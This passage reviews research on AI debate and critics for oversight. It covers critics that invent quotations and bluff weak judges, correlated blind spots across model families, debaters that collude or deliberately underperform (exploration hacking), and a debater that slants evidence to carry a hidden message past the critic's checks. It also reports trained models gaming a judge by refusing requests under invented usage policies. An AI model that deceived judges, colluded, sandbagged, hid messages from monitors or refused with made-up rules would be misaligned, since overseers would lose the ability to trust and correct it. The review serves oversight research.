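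The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without it, long critiques won almost every time and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. A critic that always wins is useless for training because correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward. The critic also starts with an advantage, since it can tailor its attack to a finished solution while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. The limit partly offsets that advantage. Critics allowed 150 words were more aggressive than those allowed fewer and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy held steady.

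### Helping a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems by itself. The model without a critic exploited this judge very quickly. One critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped more, bringing accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal.

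*When does debate help a weak judge* left open whether later rounds of debate help while the debaters are being trained. Later rounds barely changed the verdicts of Elasky and colleagues' judges when the debaters weren't being trained. Kenton and colleagues' result suggests that later rounds can help during training, at least for a judge that needs the help.

With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer responded in capital letters and made accusations of its own. The judge nevertheless relied more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, perhaps because the proposer could dispute invented quotations.

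In another experiment, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently detect many errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

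The rules may have contributed, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning. If the critic exposes a false step, the answer may still be correct, so the judge has to work it out without being able to trust the solution. In the theorems about debate, the judge only has to check one disputed step, which is much easier.

### Why one judge failed and the other held up

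In both 2026 experiments, the critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and the proposer's answers improved. But one judge became much less accurate and the other didn't. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability from the start | Hard for the model at the start |
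| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Final message | Critic | Critic, except in versions with a rebuttal |
| Judge's reliability | Fell sharply | Held up for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize the choice of problems. They think Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems, which is why the researchers had to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Easy problems give a critic few real errors to find. If 90% of solutions are correct, an honest critic with a perfect judge earns an average reward of only 0.1, and it can earn more only by getting correct solutions rejected. If 65% are correct, an honest critic earns 0.35. The critic has an incentive to invent flaws in both cases, but the incentive is stronger when the proposer is right more often.

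The evidence is stronger for the judge and the word limit, because Kenton and colleagues varied both. With the weakened judge and one critique, the critic bluffed and the judge became much less reliable. With the normal judge and no word limit, the critic won almost every time. On Kenton and colleagues' problems, either change was enough to produce a result like that of Wells and colleagues. Wells and colleagues' critic had both a weak judge and plenty of space, since a limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words.

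Letting the critic speak last may make a weak judge's problems worse, because the back-stab strategy requires a final message that the proposer can't answer, and the weakened judge did better when the proposer spoke last. But it can't explain the difference by itself, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

The groups' different measures of the judge don't explain the difference in results either. Wells and colleagues measured plain agreement with the truth, but a judge that rejects most correct solutions would also score poorly on the correlation Kenton and colleagues used.

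Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time across both experiments. The obvious next step is to repeat Wells and colleagues' training with a 100-word limit and see whether the judge still comes to reject correct solutions. Wells and colleagues suggest other changes to the rules, such as penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would fix the problem or just lead the critic to find a subtler trick.

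### Whether the critic needs training

In 2026, Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the two players separately without training any models. They used best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading a critique, a weaker model estimated how likely the solution was to be correct. They could then simulate a stronger critic by choosing the most damaging critique, and a stronger proposer by choosing the solution that did best against that critic.

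One study used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. One ordinary critique per solution prevented that drop. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques added almost nothing to the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs, where giving the proposer more room to reason worked better. A follow-up analysis in the post's comments found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique clearly helped only on the programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the critic's value may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's scores.

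This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The most likely explanation is that selection optimizes much more weakly than training. It only picks among solutions the model already writes, one question at a time, so the proposer can't gradually learn a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A frozen critic may be enough against ordinary solutions and still fail against a proposer trained for a long time to get past it.

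Neither result is firm. Kenton and colleagues give few details about their frozen critics, and Arcadia Alignment used too few questions to detect a small benefit from stronger critics. Arcadia also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. This may have weakened the critics, which often raised several false objections before they reached a real one.

An opponent may help partly because the judge is frozen. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 post, revisits Irving and colleagues' image game with a judge that sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, chosen by the agents. The researchers can vary how hard the agents optimize. With a frozen judge, a lone agent's answers became less accurate as it optimized harder, on all six sets of images. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same as optimization increased, but it was barely higher than that of a lone agent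 that picked cells at random.

When the judge instead learned from the cells the agents chose, debate worked only about as well as a lone agent. In this game, the opponent helped mainly by stopping the agent from exploiting a judge that couldn't adapt. But the judge needed the true labels to learn, and nobody has those labels for the tasks debate is meant for.

Researchers have barely begun to train debaters under the protocols with the strongest theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover–estimator debate with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and neither role learned reliably. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. But the models were weak, and their sub-claims often had little to do with the original claim, so failure at this scale is limited evidence against the protocol.

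### Better answers from dishonest critiques

If developers discard the critic after training, they may not need it to be honest. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. On this view, false objections are acceptable as long as correct solutions survive them more often than wrong ones do.

That condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time. Suppose the critic then learns to attack every solution, and the judge accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then right about 44% of the time. But a correct solution is still 28 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. This could explain how Wells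 and colleagues' proposer kept improving while its judge got worse.

A critique can be useful even when it contains an error. In one of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, a solution used an incorrect formula for the average length of a random walk. In the most effective critique, the critic tested a small case, with a single neighbor on each side of the starting point, and said that the formula gave 6 when the correct value was 4. The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbor and an average of four more to reach the other. The formula was still wrong, and the judge's estimated probability that the solution was correct fell to zero.

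But the margin that keeps training on course can disappear. In the invented example, it had already shrunk from 65 points to 28. If the critic improves until the judge rejects everything, the margin falls to zero, as presumably happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit. A developer who doesn't have the true answers can't measure the margin directly, and a high rejection rate might mean either that the critic is bluffing or that the solutions are bad.

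False objections may also change which correct answers win. A solution that is easy to defend to a weak judge will beat an equally correct one that needs a subtle argument. This may do little harm on competition problems, because both solutions end in the same number. In open-ended research, it could steer a model toward conclusions that are easy to defend and away from true ones that are hard to explain.

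Discarding the critic's messages also does not remove what the model learned by writing them. Kenton and colleagues' final model has the same weights that were trained to mislead the judge in the critic's role. Kirchner and colleagues similarly trained one network to be both helpful and sneaky. Nobody has reported whether such a model becomes more deceptive in other settings.

Kenton and colleagues also suggest running full debates from time to time after deployment to catch bad behavior. The critic's honesty would matter much more then, because people or other systems would act on what it said. If it objected to everything, its objections wouldn't help them tell bad behavior from good.

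### Tasks without checkable answers

Both experiments used mathematics so that the researchers could check the results. But debate is meant for tasks such as open-ended research or long coding projects, where a checker can't compare a final answer with the right one. Such tasks could be harder to judge because it is more difficult to tell a plausible argument from a sound one. To measure progress on them, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which plays no part in the training, in place of known correct answers.

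An experiment that did not use debate shows a danger in that plan. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, trained other models on the smaller judges' scores, and then had the gold judge assess those models' answers. Models trained against a judge that reasoned before scoring did very well with the gold judge, even on new prompts.

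The models earned high scores from the gold judge by refusing the user's request. In a typical response, the model claimed that the request violated a usage policy, made up that policy, and then judged its own refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1 also gave such responses high scores on a public test of creative writing, where an 8-billion-parameter model with this habit scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. An evaluation by a more powerful judge that had taken no part in the training would therefore have wrongly suggested that the training was very successful.

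Testing the judges in advance wouldn't have predicted any of this. On a fixed test, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet models trained against the larger judge soon exploited it in ways that the gold judge detected. Liu and colleagues didn't add a critic, which might well have flagged the usage policy as invented.

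A convincing test of debate on such tasks would therefore need some correct answers that are never used in training. Researchers could plant known flaws in research reports and ask the model to assess the reports, or ask it forecasting questions whose answers will later be known. Experts should also read a sample of the answers, since anyone who read a few of the refusals would have seen that something was wrong. Researchers should fix the length of training in advance, because choosing the best moment to stop requires labels that developers won't have.

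They would also need to compare trained critics with frozen ones, vary the length limit, and report how often the judge rejects good answers. All the runs described here assume that both players are trying to win, which might not be true of a model that deliberately underperforms in training.

Expert time will limit what such a study can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 74.7% and 72.6%, researchers would need to grade about 7,000 independent answers from each model, compared with about 350 for the difference between 70% and 60%. It would make sense to look for the larger effect first, by training well past the point where a lone model starts to fool its judge and checking whether a critic still prevents the decline.

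## Do competing systems make the same mistakes?

A critic can't expose an error that it also makes. In the DeepMind runs, the proposer and the critic shared one set of weights, and Elasky and colleagues used the same model for both roles. If that model has learned something false, the proposer may state it, the critic may miss the error, and the judge then gets no objection. Taking the critic from another company could help if differently trained models make different mistakes, but the evidence for that is mixed, and the benefit looks small.

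### How often two models miss the same error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term "false agreement" for cases in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, the rate of false agreement is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The rest comes from a tendency to fail on the same claims.

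Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives the share of false claims that both accept as 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2.5%.

| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

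The correlation can't reach 1 here because the model with more errors must make some that the other doesn't. A developer who knows only the two error rates can't tell whether the second model would expose nearly all of the first one's errors or none.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

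κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If each is right on 90% of four-option questions, both are right 81% of the time and both pick the same wrong option 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of questions, κ is about 0.36. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that slightly favor the same answer count as less alike than two that give it nearly all the probability.

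Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were on both benchmarks tested, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

All nine judges also favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). A critic might also be lenient toward similar models, but Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and left debate to future work.

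In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among the 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among the 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of such cases, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

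On the first leaderboard, agreement on errors was more strongly related to the models' accuracy than to whether they had the same developer. Two models from the same company agreed on about 2 percentage points more of their errors than two from different companies, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5 points.

Models with nothing in common could still choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. The critic misses the error in either case, but switching to a critic from a different developer is less likely to help if the claim itself is misleading.

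### Why a different family helps so little

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims. They took each model's verdicts from its text output and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They used the probes to compare the families.

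With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 4% + 5.8% = 9.8% of false claims. If replacing one of them with a model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, the total falls to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the total returns to 9.8%, and the benefit of the lower correlation is lost.

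Something similar affected the averages. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than the rest. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded them, pairing models from different families reduced false agreement by only 0.9 percentage points with one type of probe and not at all with the other. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

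Adding more models runs into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges whose errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39. By a standard formula, k correlated judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, or about 2.2 for this panel. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. Critics don't have to win a vote, however, since one that finds the flaw may be enough. For them, the more relevant result is that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

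### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing the true answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without them, by asking each model about a claim and, separately, its opposite. One pair of claims is that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

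Suppose the researchers ask two models about 100 such pairs, and both models accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The researchers can detect those 6 shared errors with this check, so they know that both models accept the false claim in at least 6% of pairs.

In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These "shared flips" are consistent and look exactly like agreement on the truth. No check based only on unlabeled verdicts can detect them, because the verdicts would be the same if the other claim were true.

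After the researchers corrected for the models' bias toward answering yes, the check detected 30% to 78% of the false agreement in text outputs, depending on the dataset. It detected as little as 5% with probes trained on both claims of each pair, because that training makes contradictions rare. The check therefore works worst on consistent models, which developers would prefer to use. A contest that penalized contradictions might also train the proposer to be consistently wrong.

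### When a critic is paid to object

The models in these studies judge fixed claims independently, whereas a critic sees a particular argument and earns a reward for finding a flaw in it, so it may check steps that it would otherwise have skimmed. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the debaters solved 60 to 74% of problems on their own but classified 76 to 91% of proposed answers correctly, so a model can evidently catch some errors of the kind it makes.

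The reward also makes false agreement easy to misread. A critic that rejects everything never accepts a false claim, so p₂ and false agreement are both zero even though the critic hasn't found any flaw. In a contest, researchers should therefore measure how often the critic identifies the real flaw.

Training makes shared errors more common because the critic doesn't catch them. In a hypothetical example, the critic can't detect 10% of the proposer's false answers and catches 90% of the rest. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of false answer by the rate at which it escapes the critic, the undetectable ones make up 53% of all false answers after one round and 92% after two. The correlation between the two systems' errors before training could therefore greatly understate the problem.

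### Two copies of one model

A copy of the proposer can still be a useful critic. It helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested. When it made a mistake, it usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than inventing an objection. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a critic that is too trusting.

Better evidence comes from comparing how a model treats its own errors and those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports such a test on questions about medical images, in which the models were not told which model wrote each answer. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how hard each model's errors were to catch.

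Other results are less consistent. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on reasoning about audio, four models were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning, and two were better. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o caught 160 of its own errors on a set of medical image questions, while five other models each caught between 149 and 170 of GPT-4o's errors. These are older models, but the result shows that using a different model as the critic doesn't always catch more errors.

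How easily a critic finds errors may depend more on the proposer's strength than on its relation to the critic. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's mathematics. All three found errors more easily in the work of Claude, the weakest of them. Gemini had the most trouble finding its own errors, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble finding Gemini's.

### Critics from another family

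In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for using a solver and a checker from different model families. They had 37 models check solutions on nine benchmarks and measured how much more often the accepted solutions were correct than the full set of solutions. The gain was largest when the solver and checker came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. The more a solver's solutions resembled the checker's, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

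Some of that advantage may come from differences in the models' ability. When a strong model checks models from other families, those models are often weaker, so their errors are easier to catch and their accuracy has more room to improve. Lu and colleagues averaged across these models without matching them in ability to models from the checker's own family.

In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the reviewers looked for errors, as a critic does. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), with five planted errors in each. One review by a new session of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64.

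Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer rather than from diversity. It found 64 errors alone, while the weaker of the two Claude reviews found at most 37. On the 29 pieces with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because a program compared the reviews with a Korean answer key and Claude had written 20 of its 30 main reviews in English.

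Song's counts also show that Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors when they were looking for flaws, so the correlations measured on fixed claims carried over for these two models. Claude missed 94 errors in its main review and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses were independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both models, but 65 were. The formula for false agreement gives a correlation of about 0.31, close to what Gorbett and colleagues found between model families.

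The planted errors are an imperfect test, however, because Claude apparently planted them itself. Since they were deliberate, the experiment may understate how many of a proposer's genuine mistakes a critic would share.

A critic from another model family can also raise new kinds of false objection. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A judge that knows less than both models may be convinced by such an objection.

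In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) came closest to changing only the model family. In their system, an advocate and a challenger quoted passages for and against a claim, and an auditor decided what each quotation showed. A program then derived a verdict or left the claim undecided. They replaced a Qwen auditor with a Gemma auditor of similar size and kept the other roles the same. On claims that the Qwen model had misjudged when working alone, 24 of 52 verdicts were wrong with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that changing the family helped.

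Working alone, the larger Qwen model and the Gemma model made very similar errors (0.78 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap). The errors of the larger and smaller Qwen models overlapped less (0.52). Both large models often declined to decide where the small one gave an answer, so in this case errors were more alike between models of similar size than between models of the same family.

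The challenger's role is the closest to a critic's. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave that role to a model from a third family, Nemotron, the outcome stayed the same for 95% of claims. This is a weak test of a cross-family critic, since Nemotron was the least accurate model when working alone, could only quote passages the other models had also read, and received no reward for winning.

Two other projects study contests more directly but leave the main question open. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), groups of debating models included a malicious member. Replacing one honest member from the same family with an honest member from another family improved the results in every setting. *Agon* (2026) describes a method that trains two different models to compete and grade each other, on the theory that their blind spots differ. The paper leaves to future work whether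 equally strong models from different families differ enough.

### Different tools and information

Developers could instead keep the same model as critic and change what it can see or do. Removing information seems to achieve little. In Song's experiment, Claude found much the same errors whether or not it could see the conversation in which it had written the work. Reviews with and without the conversation overlapped by 60%, while repeated reviews under the same conditions overlapped by 52 to 62%. Hiding the original request from the outside reviewers changed their average scores by at most three points.

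Extra information can help, apparently by making the critic more accurate rather than by making its errors more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from internal activity instead of text, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from lower error rates, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation hardly changed.

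Tools that check facts outside the model are more promising. A program that multiplies two numbers won't repeat a language model's arithmetic error. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on tasks such as sudoku, logic and school mathematics, where a checker can test an answer without being given the correct one, and less on questions of factual knowledge. But the critic still chooses what to test, so if both models misread a programming problem, the critic's tests will probably contain the same misreading. None of these studies compared a same-model critic that had a tool with a critic from another model family that had none.

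### A test that would separate family from ability

A fair test needs two models from different families, A and B, with each criticizing its own errors and the other's. Researchers would use mistakes the models made naturally on problems with known answers, and count an objection only if it identified the real flaw. The results in the table are invented.

| | Flaws found in A's errors | Flaws found in B's errors |
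|---|---|---|
| **A as critic** | 55% | 70% |
| **B as critic** | 65% | 60% |

On average, the models find 67.5% of the flaws in each other's work and 57.5% in their own, so a critic from a different family finds 10 percentage points more. Each model appears once as critic and once as proposer in both averages, so the comparison doesn't favor either arrangement just because one model is a better critic or makes more obvious mistakes.

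The researchers would need about 180 errors for each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70%, and about 730 for each to detect a five-point difference. They would also have to report how often each critic objects to correct answers, and could add a version of each critic that has tools to see which change helps more.

Developers should then train each proposer against a copy of itself and repeat the test on the errors that remain. If the other family's critic finds many flaws that the copy misses, using a critic from a different family is worthwhile. If it misses them too, the training has produced errors that neither family can detect, and the developer would need a better tool or a more capable critic.

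## Can a contest settle on an outcome that misleads the judge?

Even rivals with different blind spots can mislead a judge if neither gains by exposing the other. The contest can then reach an equilibrium in which the verdict is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads the proposer to answer almost all questions correctly.

A contest can mislead the judge in three ways. The players may compete as hard as they can under rules that favor a wrong answer, or they may stop competing. The verdict may also be right while the arguments give the judge a slanted view of something else.

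### When a wrong answer wins

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a simple game in which two debaters know every fact about the world and take turns revealing one fact at a time. They don't lie, because the judge could check. Each debater also states how likely the disputed claim is to be true. After a fixed number of turns, the judge estimates that probability from the revealed facts, and the debater whose stated probability is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

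Suppose the claim is that a machine works, which requires all ten of its parts to work. All ten do work, but the judge gives each part an independent 50% chance. Each debater has five turns. One uses them to show the judge five working parts, while the other talks about the color of the paint. The judge's estimate starts at 1 in 1,024 and doubles with each working part shown, so it ends at 1 in 32, or about 3%. A debater who said 100% would lose to one who said 3%. At equilibrium, both debaters therefore say 3% even though they know the machine works, and the judge sees no disagreement.

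If each part works 50% of the time, as the judge believes, all ten work in only one machine in 1,024. In every other case a debater can point to a broken part, and the judge correctly concludes that the machine doesn't work. But if each part works 99% of the time, all ten work in about 90% of machines, and the judge is wrong about every one of those.

The judge in this game ignores the fact that debaters choose their evidence. A shrewder judge would also take into account that no debater had shown it a broken part.

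Other questions don't allow that inference. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its switches are up, and the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The judge will put the chance that the lamp is on at 50% until it has seen every switch. If there are more switches than one debater can reveal alone, both debaters do best by saying 50%, whether the lamp is on or off. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate of this kind reaches the truth if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, but with even one more relevant fact, the verdict can be completely wrong.

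If the judge instead expects nearly all the switches to be down, each "up" switch it sees reverses a confident opinion, and the last speaker can win. Developers can detect this by repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed. A large change in the judge's final estimate suggests the debate isn't tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, since the debate hasn't settled if the last statements still change that opinion.

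Reversing the order wouldn't help in the machine example, because the judge ends at 3% whoever goes first. It also wouldn't help when one side has a few strong facts and the other has many weak ones. Suppose 40 facts support a true claim and each doubles the odds in its favor, while five facts oppose it and each divides the odds by three. If the judge starts at even odds and each side gets five turns, the judge ends at odds of 32 to 243, or about a 12% chance that the claim is true. All 45 facts together would have made the claim almost certain. A judge that knew how many facts remained could at least tell that the debate had ended too early, because the last supporting fact was still as strong as the first.

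A debater can also waste its opponent's turns by raising an obscure apparent problem whose solution is equally obscure, so the opponent has to spend one or more turns explaining the solution. Kenton and colleagues' word limit on critiques leaves less room for this, but under a similar limit on replies, answering each distraction would use up more of the space available.

Much of the trouble in these examples comes from the rule that debaters may reveal only single facts. Kovařík and Carey think debate needs broader claims that debaters must then defend. If one debater could claim that all ten parts work, the other would have to name a broken part to refute the claim, and couldn't. The method from the prime-counting debate would settle the question about the lamp.

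Broader claims make other tricks possible, including obfuscated arguments. Irving and colleagues describe a trick in which a debater simulating a random process chooses the outcome of each step, so that every step is plausible but the overall result is not. Any single coin toss can come up heads, for example, but 20 heads in a row occur about once in a million tries. The doubly-efficient protocol prevents this by having both debaters contribute to each random number.

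### When the players stop competing

In a single zero-sum debate, a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up reward, and the proposer can offer it nothing in return. If the designers change the rewards so that both sides can do well together, Kovařík and Carey expect deals of the form "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

Repeating the debate doesn't create such a deal by itself. Two debaters could take turns losing, but each would then win half the time, which is no better than competing honestly. The debater whose turn it was to lose could also do better by exposing the lie.

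Repetition matters once the players share an interest in the false verdict. In an invented example, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and each false verdict also gives both players a benefit b. In a single debate, a critic that exposes the lie gets 1, while one that stays silent gets b − 1, so silence pays only if b is greater than 2. Now suppose the players expect to meet indefinitely, value each debate at 99% of the one before, and return to honest competition for good if either exposes a lie. For the player that loses first, silence pays if

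b / (1 − 0.99) − 1 / (1 + 0.99) > 1.

The first term is the total benefit from all the false verdicts, and the second is the reward a debater gives up by losing first and then taking turns. Silence is now the better choice for any b above about 0.015, so a very small common interest is enough. But training usually rewards each debate separately. A model could keep such a deal only if it gave weight to later debates and recognized when it was in one.

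Copies of one model are the players most likely to have a common interest, because they share any aim beyond winning. They may not need to communicate, since each can predict what the other will do. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This wouldn't help if the lie also served the aims of the debater that discovered it. Irving and colleagues also note that a system able to hack the debate software could end the competition by making both sides win.

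Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned systems could easily collude. They propose starting debate training before models have misaligned aims, and training them so that, from the start, they gain nothing by colluding. This gives little assurance about a model that acquired such aims before the debates began.

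Training can also leave a critic silent without any deal. A critic that never raises an objection never earns the reward for it, so training can't make the objection more common. If a critic would raise it once in a million debates, there is a 90% chance it never comes up in 100,000. A model might also avoid a strategy on purpose so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. In a 2026 experiment on small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weak judges and longer debates slowed the removal of deliberate underperformance.

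### A right verdict with a slanted transcript

A debater can also mislead the judge when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing for that answer wins. But it chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody had asked about the cause.

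Holland and colleagues distinguish the debater's task objective Φ, which is to win, from a latent objective Ψ, which is any other effect it wants to have on the judge. It maximizes

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is how much it cares about the latent objective, while keeping its chance of winning above some acceptable level. If many different arguments would win, it can choose the one that best serves the other aim.

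At each step of the doubly-efficient protocol, the proposer reports the probability of a particular answer, such as the chance that a human would say yes to a small question. The critic makes its own estimate from samples and objects if the two differ by too much. Honest estimates vary by chance, so the critic has to tolerate small differences, and a small deliberate bias can go undetected. With K = 1, the critic objects to a gap of 1 in 300. A constant bias of less than 1 in 2,400 has almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning.

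Such a bias reveals almost nothing in one step but a lot over many steps. A coin that lands heads 50.04% of the time seems fair over 1,000 tosses. Over ten million tosses, it gives about 4,200 extra heads, while chance typically shifts the count by about 1,600. Holland and colleagues prove that the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the bias, until the judge could work out the whole hidden message.

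At K = 1, this would take on the order of millions of steps, so the formal result is not very alarming for short debates. The bridge example is more worrying because a debater that chooses among true facts in ordinary language can probably slant its case much faster. But the theorem doesn't cover that case, and Holland and colleagues didn't test any models. Their measure also counts information available to an ideal reader, even if a real judge missed it or drew a false conclusion from it.

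Their proposed remedy lets the critic object to a pattern as well as to a single step. The judge averages the differences between the proposer's estimates and human judgment over the last W steps, so random errors mostly cancel out and a constant bias remains. The smallest bias this reliably catches shrinks in proportion to 1/√W, and at K = 1 a window of 256 steps is enough to catch a bias of 1 in 2,400. An honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a proposer with a detectable constant bias wins less than 1%.

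A longer window takes the judge more work to check. The check tests only for a bias in one direction, so a debater could push its estimates up on some steps and down on others, keep the average near zero, and still send a message. Holland and colleagues do not claim that their check keeps a transcript free of hidden information.

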